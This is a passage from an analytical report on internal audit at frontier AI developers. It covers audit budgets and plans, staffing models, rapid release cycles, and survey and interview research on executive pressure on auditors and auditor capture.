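METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) came closer to the subject matter of an internal audit. It covered a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. The pilot assessed each company as a whole instead of a particular model. Four competitors, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access, which suggests that secrecy is not an absolute barrier to outside review, though the companies were free to decline.

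### What an employee could see

An internal auditor with a strong charter could see things that neither METR nor Apollo could. She could draw her own sample from the full data set instead of being given one, and check whether the examples the company gave METR were typical. She could also read unredacted board minutes, attend staff meetings about test results and follow up on fixes. If internal audit also received whistleblowers' complaints, she would not need to ask management whether there had been any.

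She would also hear things by accident. Homewood and colleagues list casual conversations as a source of operational information, and someone who eats lunch in the building every day will have many more of these than a reviewer who joins scheduled calls. An engineer might mention that the monitoring software was down last weekend, which no outsider would have thought to ask about.

Giving an employee this access is also less risky, because the material stays on the company's own systems. But she could still steal it, so she would need the same monitoring as anyone else who handles it.

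A developer could try to get some of these advantages by embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside the company for months but stay employed by another organisation. How much they learned would depend on the terms of the placement. An evaluator who can attend any meeting and search the logs has most of an internal auditor's access, and may also be free to publish, but one who needs a manager's approval for each document has no more access than an ordinary outside reviewer. The agreement should also say who can end the placement, and the chief executive should not have that power.

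An internal auditor normally cannot tell the public what she found, and she may know less about testing models than METR or Apollo does. Internal and outside reviewers could make up for each other's weaknesses. When METR sends a developer its checklist, an internal auditor could check each answer against the underlying records before the developer returns it. METR could then rely on answers checked by someone independent of management, and the most sensitive records would not have to leave the company.

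## Budget, staff and the audit plan

Auditors who are allowed to read every log also need enough time to do so. Executives who dread a particular audit can delay it until the next year without forbidding it. They can leave a vacancy unfilled, turn down a request for an outside specialist, or ask the auditors to spend the spring advising on a new policy. Each of these decisions may have a sensible explanation.

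An audit budget that stays the same can also become less adequate as a company grows. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. If a company doubles in size and keeps the same two auditors, each has twice as many people's work to cover.

### Rules about money

The Institute of Internal Auditors expects the board to approve the audit plan, the budget and a resource plan covering staff and technology. The chief audit executive must seek the board's approval for the budget and judge whether her resources are sufficient. If they aren't, she must work out how to get more and tell the board what effects the shortage will have. The board should discuss resources with her at least once a year, preferably every quarter, and consider the auditors' skills as well as their number.

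The chief audit executive must also explain to the board and senior management why any high-risk area is missing from the plan, and tell them if someone has asked her to replace an audit with advisory work. The board must approve significant changes to the plan, and the Institute gives postponing an audit of a major risk as an example. These rules would expose most of the quiet ways to avoid an audit, provided she uses them.

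Perhaps the most useful provision is a non-binding recommendation that the audit plan list the next audits the team would have done with more money. The list helps directors, who can't easily tell whether $2 million is a reasonable audit budget but can decide whether to go without an audit of the company's defences against model theft.

The Standards set no minimum budget for internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors–Australia's *Resourcing Internal Audit* (2023), written to help audit committees judge whether resources are adequate, says there is "no simple formula" for setting one. The chief audit executive must therefore judge when a cut is deep enough to impair the auditors' independence, and she may hesitate to say so if the executives who want the cut also decide her pay.

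### From risks to a plan

Auditors can't examine everything, so they need a way to choose what to audit. They could visit each department in turn or cover whatever the law requires. Gomez and colleagues recommend risk-based planning, which puts the most effort where residual risk is highest, and describe it in five stages.

The auditors first learn the company's goals and how much risk it will accept, mostly from strategic plans, board papers and the safety framework. They then list and rate the risks, typically by likelihood and impact. In a hypothetical example from Gomez and colleagues, three risks share the top score of 15: a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing the model, theft of the model's weights by a foreign state, and help with biological or similar weapons. A dangerous-capability test that misses something important scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model by insiders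 scores 8.

Gomez and colleagues do not explain the scale behind these scores. A common method rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, which works badly for rare disasters. A catastrophe with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, while a frequent nuisance with likelihood 4 and impact 2 scores 8. An AI developer using this method should separately review any risk with an impact of 5, whatever its total score.

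Whoever supplies the risk ratings can also influence the audit plan. If the head of research persuades everyone to rate a risk 6 instead of 15, the audit of that risk may disappear from the plan without any cut to the budget. The Institute of Internal Auditors says auditors should rely on management's information about risks only once they have concluded that the company's risk management works. A new audit function won't have reached that conclusion yet, so it will have to do much of the risk assessment itself in the first year.

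In the third stage, the auditors list everything they could audit, known as the audit universe. To do this for the cyberattack risk, Gomez and colleagues trace how an attack could happen and mark each point where the company might stop it. This produces five auditable units:

- the test of what the model can do
- the classifiers that block dangerous answers
- the monitoring of customers after release
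- the response to incidents
- the decision to release the model

The auditors then write the plan, which lists what they will audit, when, and the days and skills needed. The board approves it. In the last stage, the auditors carry out the audits and report each problem with a rating, a recommendation, management's response and the name of the person who has to fix it. They later check that the problem was fixed, which takes some of next year's time.

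### What 280 days buys

Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit plan that allots 100 days in the first quarter to auditing the company's tests of cyberattack capability, 100 in the second to the safety classifiers, and 80 in the third to incident response. A quarter has only about 65 working days, so these figures make sense only as auditor-days, each being one day of one person's work. The three audits together need 280.

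The sample needs 1.75 full-time auditors if each has 160 days a year for new audits after holidays, illness, training, administration and checks on old findings. Two auditors would supply 320 days, leaving 40 in reserve.

Even two auditors would fall behind, because together they supply only 80 days a quarter and the first audit needs 100. That audit would run about three weeks into the second quarter, so the classifier audit would start late. The incident-response audit, due in the third quarter, would finish around the middle of the fourth.

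Suppose the company cuts the 280 days by a third, to 187. The first two audits need 200, so even if the chief audit executive cancelled the whole incident-response audit, the classifier audit would still be 13 days short. Gomez and colleagues included incident response because the remaining risk was high and the capability was untested. Without that audit, the board would lose its evidence on whether the company could contain an attack that had already begun.

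She could instead trim all three audits by a third. An executive might prefer this because the plan would look almost the same. But planning and reporting would take roughly as long as before, so the cut would fall mainly on testing. If those tasks take 30 of an audit's original 100 days, cutting the audit to 67 days reduces testing from 70 days to 37, or by nearly half. The auditors might then be able to offer only limited assurance. It would usually be better to cancel an audit openly, since directors are more likely to notice a missing audit than reduced testing.

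The sample covers only part of a year's plan, and all three audits address the cyberattack risk. Some of the work would help with other risks, because a company uses the same incident-response team for many kinds of emergency. But the sample has no audit of defences against theft of the weights, even though that risk also scored 15. A chief audit executive with only 280 days would have to explain this gap to the board.

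Schuett (2023) gives a much lower estimate in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, an earlier version of his 2024 article. He suggests that an audit might take two or more people two to four weeks. With two people, that is 20 to 40 auditor-days, so 280 days would cover 7 to 14 audits instead of 3. Some of the difference may come from scope, since checking one policy takes less time than testing a classifier. Neither estimate is based on experience at a frontier developer, so a company should expect its first budget to be wrong.

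### Auditing models, systems and governance

The cost of an audit also depends on what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues compare their three levels of audit:

| Level | Cost | Disruption to releases | How fast the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | Fast |
| System | Medium | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Low | Low | Slowest |

Model audits need scarce specialists and repeated tests, and they can delay a release. Their results also become outdated quickly because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. A classifier that blocked every known attack in March may fail against a new one in May. However, many developers already let outsiders test their models before release, so some of the necessary equipment and procedures exist.

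System audits cover areas such as access to unreleased models, logging and protection of the weights. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work with established methods, and the systems usually change less often than the models. Governance audits cost the least because they rely mostly on documents, interviews and walking through a decision with the people who made it.

Governance findings about AI developers may go out of date sooner than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They say these findings stay valid longest because oversight structures rarely change, but OpenAI's board changed within days in November 2023, and Anthropic has rewritten its scaling policy. A governance audit finished the week before either event would have gone out of date faster than many model tests.

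Governance audits cost less than model audits, but they can't establish whether a classifier works. A company short of money may be tempted to cut the model audits first, since they take 200 of the 280 days (71%) in the sample plan. Its board could then receive several favourable reports about how carefully executives make decisions without learning that the test results behind those decisions were wrong.

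Gomez and colleagues also describe a combined approach, which costs the most but lets auditors follow a problem from one level to another. A small team could do this for a single risk, such as cyberattacks. It might check one capability test, trace the result to the release decision, and see whether the monitoring team knew about it. The board would learn more from this than from three separate audits of unrelated subjects.

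### Employees, outside firms, or both

A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or keep a chief audit executive and a small team who bring in specialists for particular audits. The last arrangement is co-sourcing. Gomez and colleagues rate how much risk each choice carries:

| | Independence and credibility | Expertise | Information security | Cost and flexibility |
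|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

Auditors employed by the company know it well and can switch to an urgent audit without negotiating a new contract. But they take time to recruit, and outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially.

An outside firm can start quickly and has seen how other companies handle similar problems. It probably knows less about the developer's technology, and the developer must give it access to sensitive material. The "low" rating for independence seems too favorable for a firm that wants its contract renewed.

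Co-sourcing ranks best in their comparison, though it takes more coordination and the company must decide who owns each finding. It also suits the uneven workload in the sample plan, since specialists could supply the 20 auditor-days that the first quarter lacked. Companies can also change their arrangement later. The British online bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

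One drawback of outside help is that it is easy to cut. Suppose specialists do half the work on the two model audits, or 100 auditor-days. If their days cost the same as employees' days, a one-third cut in the sample plan removes 93 days, and the company could take nearly all of them from the specialists by not renewing a contract. It would then lose most of the people who could test a model while keeping every employee. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants the board to approve an adequate budget for both outsourced and in-house audit. For a co-sourced function, the board should ask to see the specialist budget separately.

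### People who understand both auditing and AI

Money won't help if there is nobody suitable to hire. Schuett wants auditors who understand how companies build advanced models, know how to audit, can keep secrets, and care about the risks to society. He doubts that any candidate has all these qualities. In a chief audit executive, he values audit experience and a willingness to have difficult conversations over deep knowledge of AI, but he admits he has no recommendation for finding such a person.

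Schuett suggests two ways to fill the other positions. The first is to hire experienced auditors from other industries and teach them about AI. They would already know how to collect evidence and write findings that hold up when challenged. But Schuett worries that auditors used to risks like lawsuits and bad publicity may not appreciate how much is at stake when a model could cause a catastrophe.

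The company could instead hire specialists in AI governance and teach them to audit. Schuett thinks they would be easier to find, but they may not learn fast enough or understand what is politically feasible inside a company. He also fears that hiring "weird" AI governance experts could look bad. That seems minor, since a board that needs to know whether a biological-weapons test works should care little whether the auditor looks conventional.

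Schuett recommends a mixture of career auditors and AI specialists. This works best if they work together on the same audit, which his suggestion of at least two people per audit makes possible. The career auditor can insist on seeing the original records, while the AI specialist can notice that a test was too easy. Much of this benefit would be lost if a company sent its career auditors to examine governance and its AI specialists to examine models.

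The Institute of Internal Auditors also allows companies to borrow experts from other departments as guest auditors, and to rotate employees through the audit team for a while. Both arrangements would give a developer's auditors quick access to its safety researchers. But a borrowed researcher soon returns to her old boss, so it would be sensible for her to explain the technology to the auditors and leave the conclusions to them.

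### Three releases in sixty days

According to Gomez and colleagues, companies commonly audit high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every one to two years, and low-risk ones every two to three. More frequent full audits are rare even in dangerous industries, because each one can take weeks to prepare, carry out and write up.

The audit plan can change much more often than the budget or staff, because revising it takes mainly the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues therefore consider an annual plan with periodic updates the minimum for AI developers. To show how fast priorities can shift, they cite two disclosures by Anthropic. In August 2025 the company reported that humans were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer would have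 needed review before the end of the year.

For urgent questions, auditors can do a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. Gomez and colleagues take this method from the Global Fund, an international health organisation that used it to examine a reduction in its funding for countries. Even a rapid review would have struggled to keep up with Anthropic's releases in 2026. The company released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, 9to5Mac and Reuters. The gaps between them, 39 and 21 days, were both shorter than six weeks.

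A rapid review of Opus 5 that began on its release date would have finished between September 4 and September 18, after the next model was out. A six-week review of Fable 5.1 would have been half finished when Opus 5.5 appeared. Rapid reviews also use up a small team's reserve. Six weeks of work by two people takes 60 auditor-days, and the two auditors in the earlier example had only 40 in reserve.

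Full model audits of every release would take far more staff time. Three releases in 60 days is one every 30 days, or about 12 a year. If each needed the 200 days that the sample plan gives to capability tests and classifiers, the company would need 2,400 auditor-days a year, or 15 full-time auditors, for model audits alone.

The comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, who work inside the company and could begin weeks before a release, while staff are still testing the model. Models released close together may share safeguards, so the board could learn something about the next model from an audit of the previous one. But the auditors would have to check what had changed, and a developer that wants to rely on an old audit should give them a list of the changes before each release.

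### The complaint that audits slow everything down

Schuett acknowledges that executives and senior researchers may find internal audit annoying, distracting and bureaucratic. It may also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4. Schuett thinks an internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessment, and that repeating parts of it could have taken weeks or months more.

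A better reason for concern is that audits take up safety researchers' time. For the riskiest subjects, the people who answer the auditors' questions, find documents and demonstrate tests will often be the ones trying to make the model safer. Gomez and colleagues therefore count the audited staff's time, along with the size of the audit team, as a limit on how often a company can audit. Doubling the audit budget would not help if the same five researchers had to attend twice as many interviews.

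Auditors could spend less time on individual models and more on the systems and governance that all the models share. For example, they could confirm that the company always reruns its dangerous-capability tests after changing a model. That finding would stay useful through several releases and require few interviews with researchers. However, it would show only that the company ran the tests, and someone would still have to examine some of them closely to find out whether they were any good.

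Developers can also automate part of the work through continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time. In the earlier misuse monitor example, a program could count the conversations that bypassed screening each night and alert the auditors the next morning, without anyone having to be interviewed. Gomez and colleagues think the method fits system controls best. It is expensive to build, needs skills that audit teams often lack, and collects sensitive data. Someone must also check that the software works, and each such check could itself need checking.

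Schuett replies that some delays are worth having, because a delay to fix a flawed risk assessment would serve society and perhaps the developer too. This is persuasive if the flaw is serious, but auditors also find minor faults. A company that stopped for every one of them would never release anything, and its executives would soon have a good argument for cutting the audit budget.

Continuous checks and audits of shared systems could cover most releases, with a full model audit only when something important changes. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing more often after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in capability or a test result that crosses a threshold. The board should decide in advance which of these events will delay a release until the auditors finish, because the pressure to go ahead will be strongest in the week of the launch.

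### Who could reverse a cut?

Gomez and colleagues don't specify a budget, a ratio of auditors to other staff, or anyone with the power to overrule a cut. They recommend that the board approve a plan that includes resources, so a board following their advice would at least see the number of audit days. But they don't say what should happen if management later cuts some of those days.

Schuett suggests starting with a chief audit executive and two full-time auditors, then growing to between three and five auditors over two years. He thinks a larger team might be necessary if the company grows a lot or its models become more dangerous. He doesn't propose a ratio of auditors to employees, but two auditors at a company of 1,300 people would be one for every 650. He considers it impossible to estimate the cost in general. In his plan for building the team, he doesn't say who could stop management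 from shrinking it.

A fixed ratio would keep the audit function growing with the company, but it would be a poor measure of how much work the auditors need to do. A company of 200 people could build a model as dangerous as one from a company of 2,000. It would make more sense to work out how many auditor-days the high-risk areas in the audit plan need.

The audit committee could set the internal audit budget and require its own approval for any reduction, including a hiring freeze or a cancelled contract. Executives could still propose a cut, but the chief audit executive would first give the committee a list of the audits the cut would eliminate. Directors who also wanted to save money could still approve it, but the minutes would record which audits they had agreed to drop.

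## Whether internal audit withstands pressure and improves results

Executives can influence auditors in ways that leave no record, unlike a budget cut that the audit committee has to approve. A company can follow every rule on appointment, access and funding while its auditors gradually stop reporting anything unwelcome.

### Interference and capture

Executives openly interfere with an audit when, for example, they order the auditor to delete a finding. Capture occurs when management informally controls a formally independent reviewer of its work. A captured auditor may never receive an order, because she already knows what the executives would like to read.

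The auditor of the misuse monitor learned that analysts were closing alerts without reading them. If the head of security tells her to drop this from the report, she can go to the audit committee. But if she has worked with him for three years and will need his help with the next audit, she might soften the finding herself and write that "alert handling could be more consistent at busy times". She would then have no interference to disclose, and the directors would have no reason to ask about any.

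Schuett names capture by senior management as one of the key limitations of internal audit at AI developers. Capture is harder to study than interference. Most auditors can say whether anyone ordered them to change a finding, but an auditor who has come to see things as management does is unlikely to report it on a questionnaire. Most evidence on interference therefore comes from surveys, while most evidence on capture comes from long interviews and observation.

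### How often executives press auditors

Patricia Miller, a former global chairman of the IIA, and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the Wisconsin School of Business, studied what they call political pressure on internal auditors. Miller defines it as leaders using their authority to manipulate audits or audit reports, for personal benefit or to protect the organisation. The two interviewed 23 people at large companies and government bodies, ran a focus group, and sent a short survey to chief audit executives in North America.

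*Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) reports that nearly 55% of the chief audit executives surveyed said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding. Forty-nine percent said they had been told to stay out of a high-risk area, and nearly 32% said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else. The sample was 494, according to *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors' objectivity* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015).

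These figures are high, but they count a chief audit executive who received one such order in twenty years the same as one who receives them every quarter. People with a bad experience to report may also have been more likely to respond. The survey didn't measure how many auditors obeyed the orders, so the percentages don't show that pressure was "forcing them to manipulate audit findings", as the school's announcement puts it.

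A much larger survey from the same year found lower rates. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports that, of 10,055 internal auditors of all ranks around the world, 23% said they had been directed to "suppress or significantly modify a valid internal audit finding" at least once, 65% said they never had, and 11% preferred not to answer. Among chief audit executives, 29% said they had.

Rittenberg thinks this corroborates the earlier survey. It does support the claim that pressure is common, but 29% is little more than half of 55%. The wording may explain some of the gap, since the global survey asked only about *valid* findings and *significant* changes. He also suspects that many who declined to answer were under pressure not to, which would bring the total to about a third. He may be right, but people skip survey questions for many reasons.

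The global survey also asked the people who had felt pressure where it came from, and allowed more than one answer. Here are the main sources:

| Source of pressure | Chief audit executives | Staff auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 15% |
| Operations management | 25% | 21% |
| Chief financial officer | 24% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 7% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% |
| The internal audit department itself | 9% | 44% |

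Chief auditors most often face pressure from the chief executive. Pressure from the board is more surprising, because independence rules mostly work by moving power over the auditor from management to the board. Those rules don't help when the directors themselves want a finding suppressed.

The survey can't distinguish between two possible explanations of the 44% figure for staff auditors. Rittenberg suggests a harmless one, that inexperienced auditors may raise trivial issues or write them up badly, and their bosses then correct them. The figure could also reflect capture spreading through a department, if a chief auditor removes findings from her staff's drafts because she knows they would annoy the chief executive.

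Auditors in small teams were more likely to report pressure than those in most large ones. In teams of one to three people, 27% said they had experienced it, against 16% in departments of 300 to 999. Auditors in the larger departments refused to answer somewhat more often, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, Schuett suggests starting with a chief audit executive and two auditors, and a team of that size would be in the group that reported the most pressure.

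### The price of resisting

Rittenberg also asked what had happened to auditors who resisted pressure. The most common penalty was exclusion from meetings, which 33% reported for themselves or their team. Another 18% reported lost opportunities, 4% budget cuts, 1% demotions, and 1% pay cuts. Other answers included gossip, frozen pay rises, and the outsourcing of the whole audit department.

The survey probably understates the harshest penalties, because auditors who lost their jobs may have left the profession before it took place. Miller lists cases of dismissal, negotiated departure, personal threats and the silent treatment among the people she interviewed.

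Even so, the formal protections don't match these penalties. The Standards cover in detail who may remove the chief auditor and who approves her budget. A missing calendar invitation is much harder to complain about to a board, because it could always be an oversight. But an auditor who isn't at the meeting where staff discuss a model's test results won't know which results to ask for. An AI developer's charter could list the meetings she may attend, so that leaving her out would at least break a rule.

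The usual motive for the pressure is to avoid embarrassment. In a smaller group of 278 auditors who described what had happened, at least 70% said that an operational audit would have reflected badly on important managers. Executives' misuse of company money was a much less common reason. This is discouraging for internal audit at AI developers, because a failed safety test or a broken monitor can embarrass a manager who has done nothing dishonest.

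### Disputes that went to the board

The interviews for Miller and Rittenberg's study include cases that show what the auditors knew, whom they told, and what happened next.

At a major US retailer, auditors found what the chief audit executive called "significant technical control issues". The director of IT wanted some of the key findings removed before the report went out. The chief audit executive reported them anyway and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, said that confidence in the quality of the audit work had settled the dispute.

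Auditors at a large government agency began with a routine review of profit-sharing under a subcontract and ended up investigating fraud, which raised the question of whether they had exceeded their scope. Miller considers the board's support critical to their finishing and reporting the audit.

Other auditors did worse. In one case, an executive gave the chief executive and the board his own version of events before the chief auditor could present hers, which swayed the conclusion. In another, a chief auditor took an issue to the board despite an executive's objections and was then shut out of important executive meetings. One chief executive, on a lawyer's advice, refused to meet the auditor so that he would have no direct knowledge of the problem.

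Good evidence mattered at the retailer, where the dispute was about facts the auditors could prove, and a board willing to listen mattered at the agency. But reaching the board did not protect the auditor who lost her place in the meetings. Directors who receive an uncomfortable report should check six months later whether its author is still invited to meetings and still has her staff and access to information. They should also hear from her before, or at least alongside, the executive she has criticised.

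Internal auditors have sometimes exposed major problems, most famously the accounting fraud at the telephone company WorldCom in 2002. Famous cases are weak evidence of how often internal audit succeeds, though, because findings that auditors quietly drop go unreported.

Written commitments have limited effect. Rittenberg points out that Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, had a code of ethics that listed respect and integrity among its values and made employees sign it. He thinks its leaders' behavior had more effect. He makes a similar comment about Wells Fargo, an American bank whose culture conflicted with its code.

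Rittenberg told the Journal of Accountancy that he was surprised by how quickly a company's culture could change, often after a new chief executive arrived or investors pushed for better performance. Some auditors said that behaviour their company used to forbid had become acceptable. A frontier developer preparing a stock-market listing or racing a competitor to a release is exposed to both a change of chief executive and pressure from investors, so an auditor who had the chief executive's full support last year shouldn't assume she still has it.

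### Auditors who protect the boss

The evidence of capture comes from interviews. Roussy (2013), in *Internal auditors' roles*, analysed 42 long interviews with experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. She found that they acted mainly as helpers, who supported the organisation's performance and gave guidance, and as protectors, who shielded the top manager and kept secrets.

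These auditors believed their primary duty was to the top manager and the organisation, and that they should put the manager ahead of the members of the audit committee. They had developed a matching conception of independence, which Roussy calls "grey independence". A survey about improper orders might have missed most of this, because auditors who see themselves as the manager's protectors need few orders.

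In a later study, *Internal Audit*, Roussy and Rodrigue (2018) examined the annual account of their work that chief audit executives (CAEs) give to the audit committee. They interviewed CAEs and experienced staff, and studied one organisation's internal documents in detail. They found that the auditors practised what researchers call impression management, selecting and presenting information to flatter themselves and, more importantly, the management team. "Rather than monitoring managers," they write, "the CAEs team up with them."

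That is a very clear description of capture, and the capture happened in the private reporting channel that is supposed to prevent it. Neither study establishes how common this is. Roussy interviewed public-sector auditors in one province, and civil servants may feel a loyalty to the head of their organisation that auditors at a listed company do not. The two studies do show that capture can happen among experienced professionals, and that an audit committee may receive regular reports without noticing it.

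Capture may also grow out of auditors' need for cooperation from the people they audit. Guénin-Paracini, Malsch and Tremblay (2015) used interviews and direct observation to study what they call operational independence, an auditor's ability to work thoroughly enough to detect a serious error, as distinct from the willingness to report it. They conclude that an audit depends largely on whether the people under audit want to cooperate, and that official rules alone can't secure this. So auditors cultivate good relations with the people they audit, which helps auditors find problems but can also make them less willing to act on what they find.

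This research was probably about external auditors. An earlier paper by Guénin-Paracini (2011), *Savoir transformer l'audité en un client* (roughly, "knowing how to turn the person you audit into a client"), was based on observing seven teams of external auditors from the French branch of a large audit firm. The problem should be at least as bad for internal auditors, who must return to the same people year after year.

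Daoust and Malsch, in *When the client is a former auditor*, studied 36 accountants who had left auditing and were now being audited themselves. They influenced the audit by filtering information, bonding with the auditors, teaching and coaching them, asking questions and monitoring their work. Most of this looks like helpfulness, and some of it surely is. People an AI developer hires from external testing organisations are likely to influence testing in similar ways, because they will know which evidence usually satisfies a tester and which results tend to prompt another question.

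The standard advice to auditors overlaps awkwardly with this research. Miller tells chief audit executives to build relationships with executives, meet them outside formal meetings, find areas of mutual interest and solve problems jointly. She has good reason to, because people won't confide in an auditor they don't trust. But following her advice would be hard to distinguish from the early stages of what Roussy and Rodrigue describe.

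To test whether internal audit withstands pressure, the audit committee or an outside assessor could occasionally compare the first draft of a report with the last, provided the audit team kept every draft. A finding that changed from "analysts close alerts unread" to "alert handling could be more consistent" would need an explanation. There might be a good one, since managers often correct real mistakes in drafts. The comparison would miss anything an auditor censored before writing the first draft, but it would catch many other changes and take very little work.

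### Competence and independence together

*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) has perhaps the most useful evidence for an AI developer, because it tested whether independence is enough by itself for internal audit to improve results.

Researchers surveyed the chief internal auditors of 189 companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, about the 2009 financial year. They measured the competence of each audit function by the average hourly cost of its budgeted staff and other resources. For independence, they compared the audit committee's influence over internal audit with management's. They assessed the quality of each company's accounts using measures such as abnormal accruals. An accrual records income or costs before the cash changes hands, and unusually large accruals can be a sign that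 managers are adjusting the profits.

Earlier research had added the two qualities together, and its results were mixed. Adding assumes that very competent auditors can make up for a lack of independence. Abbott and colleagues proposed that the two interact, so that each matters only when the other is present. Here is a toy version with invented scores between 0 and 1:

| | Competence | Independence | Average | Product |
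|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Company B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two companies score equally if competence and independence are averaged, but Company B scores almost three times higher if they are multiplied, because Company A's excellent auditors find problems and don't report them. The results supported the interactive view. Better accounts were associated with the combination of competence and independence, and the effect of each depended on the level of the other.

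If this carries over to AI, a developer would gain little from a skilled model evaluator whose career depends on the head of research, or from an independent accountant who can't tell a hard test from an easy one.

Abbott and colleagues didn't simply ask whether internal audit reports to the audit committee, because 96% of chief internal auditors in earlier research had agreed that it did. They warn that a reporting line nearly everyone claims may be only "ceremonial". At an AI developer, too, it would be better to ask how much say the committee and the executives each have over the auditors.

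One objection is that better-run companies may simply buy better audit. A board that pays for expensive auditors and monitors them closely would probably insist on honest accounts anyway. The researchers controlled for other differences between companies, but only those they could measure, and nobody assigned good auditors to companies at random. Hourly cost is also a rough measure of competence. The study is therefore decent evidence that competence and independence belong together, but weaker evidence that hiring good, independent auditors would fix a badly run company.

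The same objection applies to *The Real Effects of Internal Audit Function Quality* (Abbott, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, 2022), which found that companies with better internal audit invested more efficiently. The association was stronger in complex companies and in those with more investment opportunities, and AI developers seem to fit both descriptions. But it didn't appear in every subgroup tested, and investing efficiently is very different from releasing models safely.

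Experiments avoid the problem that better-run companies may also have better internal audit, but they are less realistic. *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting* describes an experiment about companies that use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. Participants thought managers were less likely to manipulate earnings when internal audit was not a training ground. This fits the worry about auditors who hope to return to the safety team, though the experiment measured what people expect managers to do, not what managers did.

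### Audited and unaudited units

Another way around the problem is to compare parts of the same company. Schuett describes a study by Carcello and colleagues (2020), who surveyed 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk.

Both kinds of unit had the same board, chief executive and auditors, so differences in how well companies were run can't explain the result. But auditors normally choose the riskiest units first, and a unit that has just had its worst year often improves the next year even without an audit. The sample of thirty-seven companies is also small.

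The bigger problem is that the study measured *perceived* risk. A manager who has spent a month answering auditors' questions and fixing what they found may feel safer because the risk has fallen, or because the auditors missed the main problem and told her that everything was fine. If an audit lowered perceived risk at an AI developer without lowering actual risk, it would be worse than no audit, because staff might release a model they would otherwise have held back.

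Schuett also cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. He found less evidence on the three lines model as a whole. The one exception he mentions is a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, where those that followed first-line and second-line practices more closely tended to perform better financially. The study didn't cover the third line.

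Overall, this evidence is moderately favourable to internal audit in ordinary companies. Several kinds of study suggest that it helps, and it would be odd if having someone competent check the controls made no difference. The size of the benefit is much less clear.

### Measuring something that has never happened

Financial reporting suits this kind of research because thousands of companies publish accounts every year under common rules, and many serious errors come to light within a few years. Researchers can therefore compare the quality of companies' accounts.

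None of this is true of catastrophic risk from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a good internal audit function would halve it to 1%, which would be a very large benefit. The chance that all five would go ten years without a catastrophe would be 36% without auditors and 60% with them. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the auditors had helped.

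Researchers would have to measure something that happens more often. They could plant a known fault in a monitoring system and see whether the auditors find it, or record how long news of a failed safety test takes to reach the board. They could also count the serious findings still open after a year. A developer could start collecting this information in the first year of its audit function.

Schuett adds that results from elsewhere might not carry over because AI companies are unusually focused on research and because a general-purpose technology has broader risks than most products. He thinks how a company applies the three lines probably matters more than whether it adopts them. The companies in the Abbott study could also hire from a large pool of qualified accountants, but AI developers have no comparable pool.

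Schuett (2024) found no earlier study of the benefits and limitations of internal audit at frontier AI developers. The case for internal audit at these developers therefore relies on analogies, the closest of which are with companies whose worst failures were financial.

### Is it all for show?

A sceptic could accept every study so far and still doubt that AI developers would benefit from internal audit. On this view, it mainly supplies legitimacy. A company sets up an audit department because regulators, investors and the public expect one, and having one satisfies them whatever the auditors find.

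The accounting scholar Michael Power provides some support for this. *Fear and risk in the audit process* (Guénin-Paracini, Malsch and Paillé, 2014) quotes him identifying "institutional fear and anxiety" as a significant reason why organisations turn risk into something to manage. If executives mostly fear blame, an audit report is valuable to them as proof that they took care. A report can provide that proof without making anyone safer, and a vague, favourable report provides it better than a specific, critical one.

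Roussy and Rodrigue's evidence fits this uncomfortably well. The chief auditors they studied made management look good to the audit committee, whose confidence presumably improved management's image with everyone else. They say their findings "cast doubts" on the idea of internal audit as an independent third line.

But the surveys are also evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that internal audit is only for show. If audit reports had no consequences, executives would have little reason to pressure auditors, shut them out of meetings or keep them away from high-risk areas. That so many executives do these things suggests that a fair number of auditors are finding problems that matter, even if some of them then give in.

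Another reply is that outside reviewers can make up for capture. They have different bosses, so a chief executive who has won over the internal auditor still has to win over someone else. How much this helps depends on where the outsiders get their information. Suppose an internal auditor and an outside reviewer each soften or miss one serious problem in four. If they work separately, both will fail on about one problem in sixteen. If the outsider relies entirely on the internal auditor's files, both will fail on one in four, and the second review will add no protection even though it looks like a second opinion.

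The pressure affects outsiders too. *Communication of the external auditor with the audit committee* (2018) drew on 53 interviews with people involved in the audit committees of 22 large French companies, and found that external auditors also manage the impressions they give. They are accountable to several parties, and the committee's wish for transparency is only one of the demands on them. An outside reviewer who wants an AI developer to invite them back is in much the same position.

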